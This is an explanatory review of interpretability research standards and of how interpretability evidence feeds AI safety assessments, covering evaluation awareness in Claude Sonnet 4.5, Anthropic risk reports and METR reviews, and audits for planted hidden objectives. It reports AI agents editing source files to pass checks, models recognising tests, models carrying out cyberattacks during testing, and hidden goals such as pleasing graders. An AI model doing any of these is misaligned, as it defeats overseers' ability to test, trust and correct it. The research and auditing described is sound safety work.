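A survey of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 suggests that researchers put much more effort into new methods than into standards (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, *Position*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). Of these papers, 77% proposed new methods, while 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. The survey also found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

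A language model produced these figures by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22. That check is enough to trust the large gap between 77% and 11%, but too small to establish how accurate either figure is.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques. More people had chosen a method because it was easy to use or popular than because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 had found explanations at least moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier studies found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

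They conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before agreeing on goals and ways to measure success. They want researchers to prioritize definitions, required properties, evaluation and practical use, but do not ask anyone to stop developing methods. Their checklist covers whether a paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness, has a clear application, and evaluates the explanation in its intended setting.

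Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that current methods may be too flawed to build a theory on. They reply that they want a framework of goals and tests for future methods, which doesn't require generalising from today's. The second is that new methods may bring practical gains sooner, but they expect sound principles to save more effort in the long run. The third and most serious is that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it. They answer that deep learning researchers could see their progress in falling error rates, while explainability researchers have no comparable signal.

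The last answer is persuasive, but it is a stronger argument for better measurement than for formal definitions. SHAP had an unusually precise definition, and researchers still disagreed about which of its scores to use. AxBench showed that prompting steered models better than sparse autoencoders did, without relying on a general theory of explanation.

### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) propose a narrower rule in *Position*, a separate paper with the same main title. They want interpretability researchers who claim that one thing causes another to state the assumptions that justify the claim, as economists usually must, and they list assumptions for each method.

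| Method | Usual evidence | An assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes after a patch | The patch did not activate a dormant pathway |
| Sparse autoencoders | Steering with a feature changes behaviour | The dictionary divides activations as the model does |
| Causal abstraction | High IIA | The search found a real alignment rather than a spurious one |
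| Probing with ablation | Removing a direction has an effect | The concept is stored in one small part of the network |

Under their rule, researchers would state in the abstract whether a paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would number the assumptions and give evidence for each one, plus a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would refute it. They would also explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

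The evidence that researchers neglect this is weaker than it looks. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section could appear. A separate audit of the main text of ten papers also found none, but the papers were hand-picked and only one person coded them. That audit also recorded no test of the claims in the paper on GPT-2's indirect object circuit, although Wang and colleagues had looked for evidence that their circuit was incomplete and found some. As Lin and Liu say, the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts.

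The rule applies only to causal claims, so researchers could try to avoid it by softening their language. In classifying published claims, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats "the model uses X to do Y" as a strong causal claim regardless of framing. Phrases such as "may encode" do not lower the level of evidence it requires. Lin and Liu worry more about boilerplate and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from routine wording.

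### Auditing after publication

Peer review can miss conflicts between studies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study used a common framework to show that both were partly right and that differences in method had made the two impossible to compare.

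Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms, which are now scattered over forums and chat servers. Contributors would use this material to develop guidelines, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. The guidelines would stay open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would need people to keep contributing, but they offer only a call for participation.

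Software could do some of the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads a study's report, runs its code and fills in a yes-or-no checklist. The agents check whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether they can reproduce the results, and whether the findings hold for new data or models. Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 interpretability projects: ten written by people, ten in which AI agents replicated known work, and ten in which AI agents investigated open questions.

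MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges on more than 80% of checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems the judges had identified, and 51 they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% when the system could not run the code or could read only the report. One report gave a correlation of 0.66, which became 0.72 when the code was rerun because the original run had used only the first 20 examples, an undisclosed limit. Another report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the model's.

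More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. The figure is high partly because MechEvalAgent ran three times and a single failure counted. Three of the study's own authors served as judges, with one assigned to each project. In early runs the agents sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade it.

Rerunning code is a good way to find missing files, selective samples and unsupported conclusions, but it may not expose a flawed method. For example, the perfect IIA scores on untrained language models could be reproducible.

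### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues tried to cover more kinds of failure with a scheme that applies the same five headings to every method.

| Dimension | What researchers should check | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's scores match the effects of real interventions | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts explain | Share of inputs on which changing them has a clear effect |
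| Stability | Whether results survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases | Agreement between seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Performance lost when they are removed |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation | Improvement in predicting the model |

The measures vary by method. For example, researchers using sparse autoencoders would compare features across seeds, while those using steering vectors would look for side effects. Everyone would report all five dimensions, including unfavourable results, and compare their method with simple baselines such as random directions.

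Using several measures together can reveal what one would miss. Two of the measures of causal validity are

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only those parts / normal performance.

In the network where A and B both copy the input, we can measure performance by the output when X is 1. Neuron A has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because B keeps the output at 1 when A is removed. The pair scores 1 on both measures. A researcher who reported only A's sufficiency could mistake it for the whole mechanism, whereas its low necessity is a reason to look for a backup.

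Barez and colleagues state several limits. Other measures could be equally valid, and the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. Results also depend on the task, so a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. Measuring all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies, and studies with human participants are slow and subjective.

### Failures that common checks miss

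Requiring everyone to use the same settings would remove only some of the disagreement. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for GPT-2's indirect object circuit under 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers responsible. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the circuit to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. Holding the evaluation metric fixed, which was the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59%. Even among circuits of the same size, the part of the statement about layers differed 27% of the time. The study covers one task in one small model, though researchers have had years to reach agreement on that task.

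A control can also fail for reasons specific to a method or model. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes tests of whether a direction lies within a subspace that represents moral content. The control draws random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions point along it. A real direction had to score above 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 to stand out from them. This test would have passed a checklist that required only that a control be used.

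Reblitz-Richardson's remedy for that case is to rescale each coordinate. A more general precaution is to check that a test can detect something already known to be there. At one position in OLMo-3, directions known to represent moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 needed to distinguish them from random directions. A low score at that position is therefore not evidence about whether moral content is present. These examples come from a single research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two models.

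Parasite features show that a common measure can flag a problem without identifying it. By the formula above, the coordinates that seemed to carry a 1 in Sutter and colleagues' addition experiment have a necessity of only 0.003. But neuron A, a real part of its network's mechanism, has a necessity of 0, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish a false mechanism from a real one with a backup. Searching for impossible carries was more informative, but that check applies only to methods that fit an algorithm to a network.

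General rules are therefore most useful when they require specific answers. In their rule, Lin and Liu ask for the assumptions behind each method, and Lan and colleagues keep separate lists of general and method-specific pitfalls. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) is more specific still, with a checklist for a single procedure, the automatic scoring of feature labels. It recommends repeating the evaluation with new random samples before using the scores to compare designs.

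Even a detailed checklist can cover only failures that someone has already discovered. A sensible checklist for causal abstraction in 2025 might have required linear maps and high IIA on new examples, but some of the parasite features found in 2026 would have passed it.

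## Interpretability evidence in safety assessments

AI developers publish documents arguing that their models are safe enough to use. A system card describes how the developer tested one model, while a risk report estimates the chance that a developer's models will cause serious harm. Most of the evidence is behavioural, meaning that testers put a model in a situation and record what it does. Developers use interpretability when behavioural tests can't answer a question, so a known weakness in the interpretability method could make the resulting safety claim wrong.

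### Testing a model that recognises tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none. As Nanda (2025) recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this was less reassuring than it looked, because the model was much better than its predecessors at noticing when it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers took activations for a prompt such as "you're in a test", subtracted those for a prompt such as "you are talking to a real user", and removed the difference while the model ran:

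v = h(test) − h(real user)

h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. The model then seemed to stop treating evaluations as evaluations, so the researchers could go back to testing how it behaves.

This works only if v represents the model's recognition of a test and little else. But the subtraction captures every difference between the two prompts, including tone and vocabulary. Using gender and language as examples, Park and colleagues showed that moving activations along an imperfect direction changes other concepts too. If v also represented some of the model's caution, removing v would directly cause misbehaviour, which the researchers might mistake for behaviour that was there all along.

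A control with random vectors helps distinguish these cases. Suppose that removing v raises the rate of misbehaviour from 0% to 6%. If removing random vectors of the same length raises it to only 1%, the increase probably has something to do with tests. If random vectors raise it to 5%, most of the increase comes from disturbing the model.

A rate that stays at 0% is harder to interpret, because the model may be well behaved or may still recognise the test through information that v does not capture. In AxBench, vectors built in a similar way were much better at detecting concepts than at steering. The model's written reasoning is only a partial check, because a model could stop mentioning a test but still recognise it.

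### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues its case on misalignment through a series of claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, rather than limited to particular contexts. The report supports this conclusion with four further claims.

| Evidence | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment |
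|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific processes used to train these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 would be relevant mainly to the alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

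The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

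Between February and August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" on the basis of behavioural evidence. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026), the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests.

The search for such incidents was behavioural too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that also involved internet access, where researchers later found a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in a first stage. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

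In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

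The review is at most indirect evidence about interpretability. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the company's reasoning but not rerun its experiments. They accept the low rating mainly because the models have limited capability, a reason that does not depend on what any method found in the models' activations. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

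This lack of access is common. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. A mistake in a paper about GPT-2 can go unnoticed for years even though anyone can download the model, and outsiders are far less likely to find one in a steering experiment on a private model.

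### Counting the same evidence twice

A safety assessment has to combine evidence from several sources, and its conclusion depends on whether those sources could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective of pleasing the system that grades it. A linear probe and an SAE feature labelled "pleasing the grader" both indicate that it does. Each result is four times as likely if the model has the objective as if it doesn't.

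The odds start at 10% to 90%, or 1/9. If the two methods make errors independently, the auditor can multiply the odds by 4 for each result:

1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9,

which is a probability of 16/25, or 64%. But both methods may assume that activity along a certain direction reflects the model's goal, when it really reflects the topic of the text. Both would then respond to any conversation about grading. If the feature simply repeats the probe's result, it adds nothing, and the calculation is

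1/9 × 4 = 4/9,

which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, and testing both methods on null models, which are known to lack the objective, can help to estimate where. Suppose that each method detects 80% of models with the objective and gives a false alarm on 20% of models without it. An auditor runs both on 200 null models, and the probe gives 40 false alarms. If the errors were independent, the SAE feature would give a false alarm on about 8 of those 40. If it does so on 20 of them, its false alarm rate after a positive probe result is 50%. Assuming it still detects 80% of the models with the objective that the probe detects, a positive SAE result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the final probability is 42%.

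The same mistake can make a model look safer than it is. With these error rates, a negative result divides the odds by 4. Two independent negative results would reduce the probability from 10% to about 0.7%, but if the second adds nothing, the probability is still 2.7%. Counting both in that case would understate the risk by a factor of about four.

The four supporting claims in Anthropic's report could overlap in a similar way. Good experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and the company presumably relied partly on alignment assessments to detect it. If models can recognise such assessments, both the past record and the new assessment become weaker evidence. METR's point about public use is less dependent on these assessments, because ordinary users are not running a test that a model could recognise, though they may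 miss subtle misbehaviour.

A reader can look for this overlap because the report lists its grounds separately and names evaluation awareness as a limitation. A table of each method's untested assumptions, like the one Lin and Liu propose, would make it easier to see when two methods share one. Combining the results into a single score would obscure shared assumptions. If the probe and the SAE feature each produced a suspicion score of 0.8 out of 1, the average would be 0.8 whether the methods were independent or identical.

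### Searching for a planted objective

The strength of a negative result as evidence depends on how often the method finds problems that exist. Researchers can measure this by deliberately putting a known problem in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a Claude model on documents about 52 invented biases in the reward models that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective.

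Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. This is good evidence that access helps auditors, but weaker evidence that interpretability does, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Four teams are also too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed.

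Automated auditors can repeat the search many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that an AI agent found the cause of this model's behaviour in 13% of investigations. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

Success rates like these limit how reassuring a failed search can be. Suppose a real hidden objective is as easy to find as the planted one, and the agent never reports one that isn't there. A search that succeeds 42% of the time will miss a real objective 58% of the time, so finding nothing multiplies the odds that a hidden objective exists by 0.58. That reduces a 10% probability to about 6%, or to only about 9% if the success rate is 13%.

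*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. Interpretability tools sometimes helped an auditing agent, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's outputs. The most effective of these had other language models write varied prompts. Some tools that did well on their own did not help the agent find more hidden behaviours, so a method's accuracy score is a poor substitute for testing it in an audit.

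The agent also found behaviours more easily in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on example conversations. Such documents were a large part of the model's training in the 2025 experiment, so success rates on that model may overstate how easily behaviours can be found in other models. A behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training could be even harder to find, and nobody can measure the success rate on problems they don't know about.

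### The turn to task-tested methods

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts wrote that interpretability had yet to produce a success story in AI safety. He gave the example of GPT-4o, which had begun to flatter its users excessively. As far as the public knew, people had noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and system prompt, without any mechanistic analysis. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected those tests to start failing as the stakes rose.

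Nanda treated Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which came soon afterwards, as a model for the field. In his view, it had solved a real problem with one subtraction, without any help from the ambition to reverse-engineer a network almost completely. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by progress on ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. It also thought most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, which was large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length.

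The team's remedy is to choose a "North Star" (a meaningful step towards safe advanced AI) and a proxy task that researchers can already use to measure progress towards it. For instance, if the North Star is to stop future models from believing they are being tested, the proxy task might be to do this for a current model. Another proxy task is to find a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model. Nanda still values curiosity-driven exploration, but his team aims to check after two weeks whether it has led to something that an objective task can confirm.

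This is a shared test, like those that exposed the weaknesses of SAEs, and it can evaluate any method, including a well-written prompt. Nanda says his team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was trying to improve reconstruction scores, and made more progress once it asked what people could do with the dictionaries.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is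 that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but have made more progress in translating activations into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translation tools in production, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

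The known failures of these tools matter more for some purposes than for others. An invented detail is tolerable in a monitor that only flags conversations for someone to check, but in an incident investigation it could lead to a false account of why the model attacked a real system. For either purpose, a description that mentions nothing suspicious is weak evidence of safety.

### When usefulness replaces understanding

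The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the pragmatic approach judges research on two "scoreboards", one for understanding and one for improving a chosen metric, and that the metric tends to outweigh understanding. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with simpler methods that skip it. Only research that beats those baselines then survives, even if nobody learned from it how the model works. As an example, yogesh cites Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which can invent details and whose descriptions can't be traced to particular parts of the activation.

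The objection is strongest for incident investigations, which try to find what caused a particular action, because a good average score on a proxy task doesn't establish the cause in a single case. It is weaker for monitoring. Researchers can use a monitor without knowing how it works if they have measured how often it misses planted problems and raises false alarms, and if the real problems resemble the planted ones. But judging how closely they resemble each other may require the kind of understanding that the metric doesn't reward.

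*Balancing rigor and utility*, which broadly supports the pragmatic turn, raises a related worry that researchers will optimise a proxy task until it no longer tracks the goal it stood for (Goodhart's law). SAE researchers had already had this problem with reconstruction error. A proxy task closer to a real safety problem should be less prone to this, but AuditBench's results suggest that the proxy still needs testing in the setting where people will use the method.

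One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, even after developing the theories. This is a good argument against requiring every project to have a proxy task, but it is less helpful for choosing among projects, because most research without a clear use does not lead to such breakthroughs.

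The pragmatic approach also limits what a developer can claim. Nanda considers fully reverse-engineering a model, "so we can say for sure there's no deception there", too narrow a goal for the field. Task-tested methods can lower the estimated chance of a hidden problem, by an amount that depends on their measured success rates, but they cannot rule one out. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. An audit that finds nothing can create false confidence as easily as a neat circuit diagram can.
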